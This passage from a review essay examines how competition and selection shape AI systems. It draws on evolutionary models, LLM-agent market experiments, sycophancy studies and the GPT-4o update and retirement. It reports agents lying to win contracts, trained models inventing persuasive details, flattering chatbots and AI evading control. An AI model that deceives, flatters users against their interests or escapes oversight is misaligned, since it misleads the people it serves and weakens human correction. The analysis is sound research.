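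AI's dependence on people can still limit the damage in another way. If AI can't restore itself and human help shrinks with the human population, AI becomes more exposed to shocks as human numbers fall. The AI population then collapses, its harmful influence fades and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that AI can't drive the human population to zero under these conditions. But selection doesn't make AI more helpful as people decline, since the share of aligned instances it favours stays the same until human help disappears altogether.

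Once AI can restore itself and keep growing without people, this protection disappears. A larger human population can do more to restore AI, so selection favours more alignment, which helps the population grow further. If the population declines, selection favours less alignment and the decline speeds up. The outcome can depend on chance. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different random shocks, AI became aligned enough to secure human growth within ten human generations. Frequent early shocks helped people because they slowed the AI population's growth while the human population was still growing.

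Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion by treating the relationship as a bargain. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. If that share is 30%, and people need 40% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, no bargain can satisfy both sides. People also keep some bargaining power if they can inflict large losses on the AI.

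Independence from people removes a limit on the harm AI can do to them, but doesn't itself cause harm. Mohseni accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could achieve all its goals without taking what they have. In the bargaining model, people are worse off when AI competes with them for resources such as land, energy and materials. A pathogen can't become independent in this way, since even one that survives for years in soil usually needs a host to multiply.

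### What nobody has measured

The models' conclusions depend on quantities for which these papers have no measured values:

- how often a failure destroys every instance of a lineage that nobody restores
- how much growth an AI system gives up by acting in people's interests
- how accurately people direct money, computing power and repairs towards AI systems that benefit them
- how well AI systems can restore themselves, compared with how well people can restore them
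- how much good aligned activity does to human populations, and how much harm self-directed activity does
- how much it costs an AI system to appear compliant or escape control, and how often evaluators notice
- how closely scores on alignment tests match the effects of a model in use
- how faithfully new models inherit helpful or deceptive behaviour

Lo and Zhao tested how much some of these uncertainties matter by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI couldn't restore itself, an assumption that favours alignment. Selection produced enough alignment to sustain human growth in 2.4% of the combinations. When people also gave rewards worth 20% of an instance's normal growth, the figure rose to 36%. With no rewards but more favourable ranges for shocks, costs, targeting and the amount of alignment people need, the figure was 99.7%.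 These figures are not probabilities of human survival, because the ranges are guesses.

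## Experiments that put language models under competition

In an artificial market, researchers can set the rules and count every copy. Some experiments copy the more successful variants and discard the rest. In others, one model changes under competition, either through further training or by rewriting its own instructions. Both designs have produced AI systems that serve people worse, but only the experiments that copy variants provide direct evidence about selection.

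### Two markets for arithmetic

The clearest evidence about selection comes from a simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues described in October 2026. Its twenty agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They answered the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for every answer it submitted, right or wrong.

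In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, and tokens were free. In the other, agents paid one unit for each token they wrote, and there was no fine for wrong answers. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model write a variation on that agent's prompt.

In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At first the average agent was right 37% of the time, so it lost about 215 units a round and went bankrupt within about five rounds. Agents in the token market at first wrote about 309 tokens per answer and lost money almost as fast. In a third, neutral condition, the researchers removed and copied agents at random. They ran each condition ten times.

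| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left | Share held by largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Under the fines, the surviving prompts asked for step-by-step work and double-checking. Under the token charge, they demanded speed and forbade any explanation.

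In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, although both conditions replaced agents at almost the same rate, about two per round. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of lineages in the token market. Selection there hadn't finished, since the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end.

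### How much of the change was selection?

The neutral condition's rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, but rewriting by a language model can by itself change a population. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), seven models repeatedly rewrote short programs without selection, and the programs converged on a narrow range of structures.

Comparing each market with the neutral condition is therefore safer than comparing it with its own starting point. By that comparison, fines raised accuracy by 27 points, about half the apparent gain. The token charge lowered accuracy by 57 points, twice the apparent loss, because selection also had to counteract any tendency of rewriting to make prompts more elaborate. Both differences were statistically significant. Answers grew longer under the fines, but they were not significantly longer than in the neutral condition, so Pilgrim and colleagues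 don't attribute the added length to selection.

The neutral condition matches the token market better than it matches the market with fines, where bankruptcies were rarer and the researchers replaced only 0.74 agents per round. The prompts in the market with fines went through less rewriting than the neutral ones, so the neutral condition may overstate how much rewriting contributed to their accuracy.

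### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

The fall in accuracy is the most important result, because the token market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection didn't create it. It arose because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so agents could work through arithmetic only by writing out the steps. Prompts that suppressed those steps saved money but produced more wrong answers.

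Accuracy and token use are therefore correlated traits. The design rules out the other obvious explanation, that agents worked out what the market paid for and cut corners. Nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. The population still became cheap and nearly useless to its customers within 25 rounds.

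Pilgrim and colleagues liken the outcome to selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it, though no agent was pursuing its own interest. The experiment supports the argument that people can breed AI systems for one trait and unknowingly get another. But the researchers knew beforehand about the link between tokens and accuracy, and chose arithmetic because of it.

Correlations of this kind can also depend on which tools the agents have. With a calculator, their accuracy would probably have depended much less on written steps, and the same token charge might have done little damage. The experiment used one model and one type of task, and the researchers adjusted some of the settings in a pilot, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to other markets.

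### Agents that know the rules

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on selection, which had no neutral condition. Twelve agents played a game in random pairs. In each pair, one agent could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. All the agents end up with more if they all give, but each does better in the short run by keeping what it has. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation, and donors saw limited information about their partners' recent behaviour.

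After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs with each of three models.

The results depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. The other two runs had the lowest average donations in the first generation, 44% and 47%, compared with 50% to 54% in the runs where cooperation grew. With GPT-4o, cooperation fell slightly in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose for a while in several runs and then collapsed.

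Selection may not explain why Claude agents became more generous and GPT-4o agents less generous. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. If Claude tends to make the strategies it reads more generous and GPT-4o tends to make them less so, donations would rise or fall even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

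Their data show a possible sign of selection. In the most successful Claude run, survivors became more generous relative to the discarded agents in six of the generations, compared with only two in the most successful GPT-4o run. These are single runs, picked for their high scores. The agents also knew the rules, including that the best half would survive, so selection, strategy and the models' habits may all have contributed.

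### Users who copy their neighbours

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. The users, rather than the agents, chose the set-up, which consisted of one of three models and an instruction to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had written strategies for each instruction in advance, as computer code, and the assistants played these against one another in groups of 4 or 64.

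After every four games, each user compared earnings with one other user at random and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same, and rose to 73% if the other user had earned more by the largest possible margin. A user who switched drew a new strategy from the existing pool. No model rewrote anything, so rewriting couldn't bias the outcome. Without selection, each instruction would have averaged about half of the population.

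In the first of the three games, each player could keep a unit or put it into a shared pot, which doubled and was then divided equally. In the second, the group avoided a disaster only if at least half its members contributed. In the third, players harvested a resource that would not recover if they took too much. The researchers ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times. Welfare in the table is the group's total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

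| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups preserve some cooperation because group-minded users sometimes end up in a group with only each other. If half of all users are group-minded, on average one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of them, and its high earnings give other users a reason to copy its members. This will almost never happen in a group of 64. A player also loses more by giving in a large group. Someone who puts one unit into the shared pot gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64.

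An assistant's instruction only partly determined its behaviour. When groups of four harvested the shared resource, 84% of users ended up with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, split almost evenly between the selfish and group-minded versions. In groups of that size, even its selfish strategies left enough of the resource for it to recover. Selection favoured a model that worked well in these groups, almost regardless of its instruction.

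A selfish assistant earned its user more than a group-minded one in the same group, because everyone shared the damage. Users in large groups therefore had good evidence that selfish assistants served their own interests, and they ended up poor by following it. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, both of which would slow imitation. Willis and colleagues present the results as where imitation tends to lead and do not predict how soon any real market would get there.

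### When aggression loses

Selection among AI agents doesn't always favour the selfish. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the design of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) with newer models. Agents played 1,000-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A population of twelve began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, and successful types replaced others until only one type remained.

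Aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the style of prompt, compared with the third expected by chance. Cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral type narrowly led in the other two.

Aggressive agents did better when they made up eight of the twelve agents at the start and 10% of moves were randomly reversed, winning 52% to 77% of runs. Their large starting share explains most of this success. With two-thirds of the population, they would have won 67% of runs by chance, and they beat that figure in only three of the twelve combinations.

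Players in a long two-person game can discourage aggression by retaliating, but a player in an anonymous group of 64 can't single anyone out. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the method of copying explains the conflict with the study of 512 users. The difference between groups of 4 and 64 in that study suggests that group size is at least part of the explanation.

These experiments also bear on whether successive models inherit a trait. The company that made a model predicted the outcome better than the model's release date did. By Zúñiga Bolívar's account, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative. But OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donation game, while its successor GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models in the prisoner's dilemma. The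 two games differ, which limits the comparison, but it gives little reason to assume that a new model will be as cooperative as its predecessor.

### Training a model to win an audience

Competition can also act through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each given a persona, then chose the version they preferred.

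One training method taught the models to imitate the version most readers had chosen. A second also taught them to predict the readers' comments. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source material throughout. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the sales messages for deception, and the speeches and posts for numbers that didn't appear in the source.

The table shows the second method. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of contests against its untrained version.

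| Task and model | Gain in win rate, points | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Flagged messages became more common in five of the six cases. The readers saw only the messages, so an invented detail could make a message more persuasive and carried no risk, which may explain the increase. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the material was not in the product description.

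Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the paper's abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

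Deception did not rise in step with success either. With the first training method, Qwen's sales pitches gained less than a tenth of a point in win rate, while the number of deceptive pitches rose 57%, from about 9 to 15 in a test of 1,024 products. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by facts such as age, education and income, and again found gains in popularity. Deceptive selling rose by 18% on average and populist language in speeches by 19%. But the use of unsupported numbers in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

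El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals and with each other, but they had no equivalent of the neutral condition, which would be a model trained on versions picked at random. Some of the change could therefore come from training a model on its own writing rather than from the readers' preferences.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. The statistical test treated these choices as independent, but only 38 people made them, so the reported significance somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. The participants also never received a product, so those drawn in by a false description had no chance to be disappointed and shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou note that real users might penalise fabrication.

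### Agents that revise themselves

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts, and a simulated client chose between them based on their public claims. After one session, the agents reflected on the result and rewrote their own instructions once. Win rates rose sharply for all six models, and most measures of deception rose too. But even without permission to deceive, the agents had made at least one false claim in more than 80% of sessions before any revision.

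Ying and colleagues call deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means that rare alternatives can't displace it once it is common. The experiment can't establish that, because it included only one revision and no population in which honest and deceptive agents left different numbers of copies. The client had no way to learn that a winner had lied, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulation may not capture how reputations develop over time.

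*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers have reputations. The sellers, which ran on GPT-4o, knew the true quality of their goods and decided what to advertise. Buyers discovered the quality after paying and left a public rating, so a seller who cheated could lose later sales. The sellers still exploited weaknesses in the rating system.

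Deception fell when the market also offered warrants. A seller could attach a deposit to a product, and a buyer who found the product worse than advertised could pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. The same sellers stayed in the market with a fresh budget every round, so cheating could reduce their sales but couldn't remove them or reduce how many copies of them were made.

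### When bad service costs copies

In these experiments, whether harm limits an AI system's spread depends on a rule the researchers wrote. Harm limited spread most clearly under Pilgrim and colleagues' fines, where agents that gave wrong answers went bankrupt and accurate ones took their place. The 512 simulated users also tended to abandon set-ups that earned them little, but not those that earned them more at other people's expense. So competition can favour good service if AI systems that serve users badly quickly lose their place.

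Nobody has yet run a market that charges for both errors and tokens, which Pilgrim and colleagues suggest as a next step, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the result. The accurate agents that emerged from one market used 283 more tokens per answer than the cheap agents that emerged from the other, and were right 84 percentage points more often. If each token cost one unit, the accurate agents would face lower total charges only if the fine for an error exceeded 283/0.84, or about 337 units. If customers checked only half of the answers, the fine would have to exceed about 674 units.

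Real harm is rarely as easy to measure as a wrong sum, which the experimenters could detect immediately because they checked every answer. A user who receives bad advice may recommend the chatbot to friends long before discovering the mistake, or may never discover it. None of these selection experiments includes harm that appears only after the system has been copied. None of them compares many variants with different levels of harm to find out whether an intermediate level spreads best, as Bonneaud and colleagues did with the finch bacterium.

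Small experimental markets are good for showing that a mechanism works, because researchers can change one set of rules, repeat the run and read every surviving prompt. They can't show how strong the same pressure is in real markets, because the fines, the price of a token and the number of rounds were all arbitrary, and real customers care about more than one quality. Developers also know a lot about why their products sell, whereas the model that rewrote the arithmetic prompts had no information about the market. That knowledge could help developers notice and reverse a fall in accuracy, or find a profitable form of bad service much sooner.

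## What deployed models show about user choice, withdrawal and copying

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets the fines or counts every copy, and products differ in many ways at once. A chatbot may gain users because it is more accurate than its rivals, or because it is cheaper, faster or more flattering. But deployment includes things the experiments left out, such as users who stay for months, companies that withdraw models after complaints, and outsiders who modify models for their own purposes.

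### Usefulness, cost and defaults

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that in an international survey by Coelho and Hale, people who said what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. People also choose AI partly for its usefulness. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) asked participants which decisions they wanted a chatbot's help with. Demand was higher for tasks where people who used the chatbot found it more useful and enjoyable.

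Usage figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that the vast majority of ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2, while only 0.1% of users still chose the older GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT gives people a recent model unless they pick another, so the shift reflects the company's choice of default at least as much as users' preference for a more capable model.

The effect of cost is a little easier to see among open models. A quantised model stores its weights less precisely, so it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Of the direct children of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, 13 were quantised and five were fine-tuned, but only fine-tuned ones had derivatives. Laufer and colleagues report that quantised models are generally far less likely to have derivatives, though a cheaper version may still suit its users well.

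Use and modification also favour different models. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot in 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a classifier that detects explicit images, while the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks downloads from the same site, attributes 21% of them to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models trained further on general data and 4% to quantised models. These figures don't separate the effect of capability from that of price or speed, which would require comparing models that differ in only one of the three.

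### Do people prefer flattery?

Researchers have tested users' preferences more directly in studies of sycophancy. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that models would abandon correct answers under pressure and gave kinder feedback on work that users claimed as their own. By Naveed and Fain's account, they also found that the human ratings developers use in training can favour answers that agree with the user, even when they are no more truthful. That finding explains how training could produce flattery, but it doesn't show whether people would return to a model that flattered them.

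*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that affirmed their behaviour, and half to one that disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than the other group did. Their average rating of how likely they were to use the AI again was also 0.6 points (13%) higher, but the researchers didn't observe how many people came back.

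The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they told the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned as much as they liked being affirmed. The experiments had no neutral version because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

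In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which to continue with. They chose the affirming AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

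Naveed and Fain compared flattery with a current model's ordinary behaviour by testing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They measured how often each version agreed with users' stated opinions, and how often its answers were still right after a simulated user had repeatedly challenged them. The table leaves out the mildly flattering version.

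| Version | Agreement with users' opinions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the studies could have missed a small difference. The accuracy figures come from separate tests, so participants may have had little chance to notice how easily the flattering version abandoned correct answers.

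Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger comparison between ordinary and stronger flattery. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the choice the user was already leaning towards, compared with 77% for a version told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

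These results are compatible if people want about as much agreement as current chatbots give them, so that they dislike a model that gives much less but gain nothing from one that gives more. Popularity would then peak at an intermediate level of flattery, much as some pathogens spread best at an intermediate level of virulence. The causes would differ, because a pathogen spreads less when it damages its host, whereas people's tastes would limit flattery whether or not it harmed them. The most popular level probably also varies with the task, since someone upset about a quarrel may want more reassurance than someone forecasting share prices.

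If selection favoured ever more flattery, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear increase in sycophancy from older to newer models. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. This counts against a runaway process, but they tested only first replies, and sycophancy may grow over a long conversation.

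### What flattery does to judgement

The evidence that flattery harms users is mixed. In their other two experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to imagine a dispute, read a reply about it and write a message to the other person. Of those who read a flattering reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one. Telling participants that a human, rather than an AI, had written the reply did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

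Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot improved some decisions. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though the chatbot mostly offered arguments for what each person already wanted to do. These conversations also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The researchers think the conversations contained enough new information to outweigh the flattery. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap barely narrowed.

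Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The two sets of experiments measure different things, though. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism in personal disputes, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, mostly in economic decisions. So a mildly flattering assistant could improve someone's investments and still make them less likely to apologise to a friend.

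Harm may also build up too slowly to show in a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI every other day. By the end, users of the affirming AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The effect is small but worrying, because users who find other people less satisfying may have more reason to return to the AI, and selection could then favour AIs that have this effect.

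### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called it "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

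Training made OpenAI's model more flattering, and selection then preserved that trait. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions without telling them.

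Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that a candidate version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, won the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and later wrote that it did so because of the positive signals from test users.

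This is the most direct evidence that users' choices helped a more flattering model spread. Unlike the laboratory studies, the A/B test recorded whether people came back. But the employees gave no figures, and HH differed from the alternatives in more than flattery, so those other differences may have contributed to its success.

Once everyone had the update, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. They complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got encouragement after jokingly proposing a café that served soggy cereal. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, two days after the release, and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

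The people who complained may not have been typical users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the online discussions it examined. Other users valued ChatGPT's validation, and some compared it to techniques from psychotherapy. It is also possible that people enjoy a compliment until they see the same model complimenting everyone, which an A/B test would be unlikely to reveal.

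The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues from this case that a company that releases an update only if its retention figures look good is selecting for retention, even if the update had a different purpose. The argument is sound, but the process is slow. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which gives selection few rounds to act, although the company also tests smaller changes separately.

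GG, the version that replaced HH, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Flattery therefore stayed in use partly because it came in the same model as useful abilities, though the two need not have had a common cause. OpenAI was choosing between whole models, so it couldn't remove the flattery and keep the abilities without further training.

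### The protests over GPT-4o's retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI said some paying subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred the old model's warmth. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *Fortune* reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described another user revolt that month, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

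The protesters had several motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign, found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of them and practical dependence in about 13%. Some people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. About two-thirds of the posts showed neither, and some objected on principle to the company choosing for its users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it.

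These users and OpenAI were selecting in opposite directions. The users wanted to keep GPT-4o, which many of them liked for its warmth, while the company had moved to a model that validated people less. In April, OpenAI had sided with its test users over its own tone team. In August, it first went against the users, then gave in to them.

It is hard to say how many people wanted GPT-4o to stay. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% covers only people who chose an older model over the default, so it probably leaves out many who would have been happy to keep GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in February 2026, and 0.1% of that would still be 900,000 people.

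GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence of selection against sycophancy, because companies routinely replace old models. OpenAI withdrew several other models from ChatGPT on the same day, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It then withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it and newer models now offered what its users had liked. The company also left GPT-4o available to developers through its API.

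Some of what people liked about GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT after the model was removed. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. The company carried over a trait from a model it was about to discard, much as a breeder might cross an old variety into a new one. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, since it can be friendly while telling people they are wrong, but it isn't clear how far OpenAI kept the warmth without the sycophancy.

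### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots offer friendship or romance rather than help with tasks, so attachment is the main thing they sell. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe Replika, an app that ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Its former head of AI said many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts.

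Such reliance would keep the app in use whether or not it was good for people, and the posts don't establish whether it was. Some users may have been right that their companions helped them, and people who had left the app without regret had little reason to post on its forums. Some OpenAI staff argued that adults should be free to use such a product, while others thought supplying the technology was too dangerous. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. By late 2025 it was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT itself.

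OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the problems, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Either way, the pattern differs from many infections, in which a very sick host often has less opportunity to spread the pathogen. Here, the people doing worst tended to use ChatGPT the most, and a company that judges its models by how often people return would count those users as a success.

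### What people change when they copy a model

Anyone who fine-tunes an open model decides what to keep and what to change. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed the family trees of models on Hugging Face using labels that uploaders attach to their models, one of which names the model they started from. Some lines are nearly 40 generations long. If the uploader of a modified model named no parent, the model looks like the founder of a new family. Models that one company released in several sizes also count as separate families.

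The researchers compared models' metadata, giving rare words more weight and leaving out merged models, which have more than one parent. Models one generation apart resembled each other more than models two generations apart, as one would expect if traits pass from parent to child. But some labels changed in consistent directions.

Licences are the best example. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes from parent model to child model, and 84% of the changes followed it. Random changes would follow such an order only about half the time. Models generally moved from commercial or restrictive licences to more permissive ones. For instance, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass its terms on and forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Derivatives released under a different licence most often had one without such conditions.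 Many of these changes may have broken the original terms, and Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement.

Modified models also tended to support fewer languages than their parents and to drift towards English. Their documentation was about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues attribute that label to the software people use for fine-tuning. A consistent change can thus come from a default setting, without anyone preferring the result.

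None of these trends shows that models with the new trait leave more descendants. They are changes between parent and copy, which the Price equation separates from the effect of selection. The two can work in opposite directions. People who modify models tend to loosen the licence, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with unrestricted licences were losing their share of downloads, mainly to models whose licences limit acceptable use. The shift in downloads may be because a few popular models happen to have strict licences, not because users like restrictions.

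People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards and publish the result. Licences and task labels don't reliably identify such models, so researchers can't tell from these family trees whether removing safeguards makes a model more likely to be copied. To find out, they would have to test the behaviour of many parent and child models and compare how many descendants each had.

### Has competition improved alignment?

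This evidence suggests that competition can reward traits that are bad for users. Boudry cites a more hopeful view from Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing towards better alignment. Rinehart points out that newer models score better on alignment tests, and that the pressure to release models gives companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, because a business won't keep paying for an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes its files.

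In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

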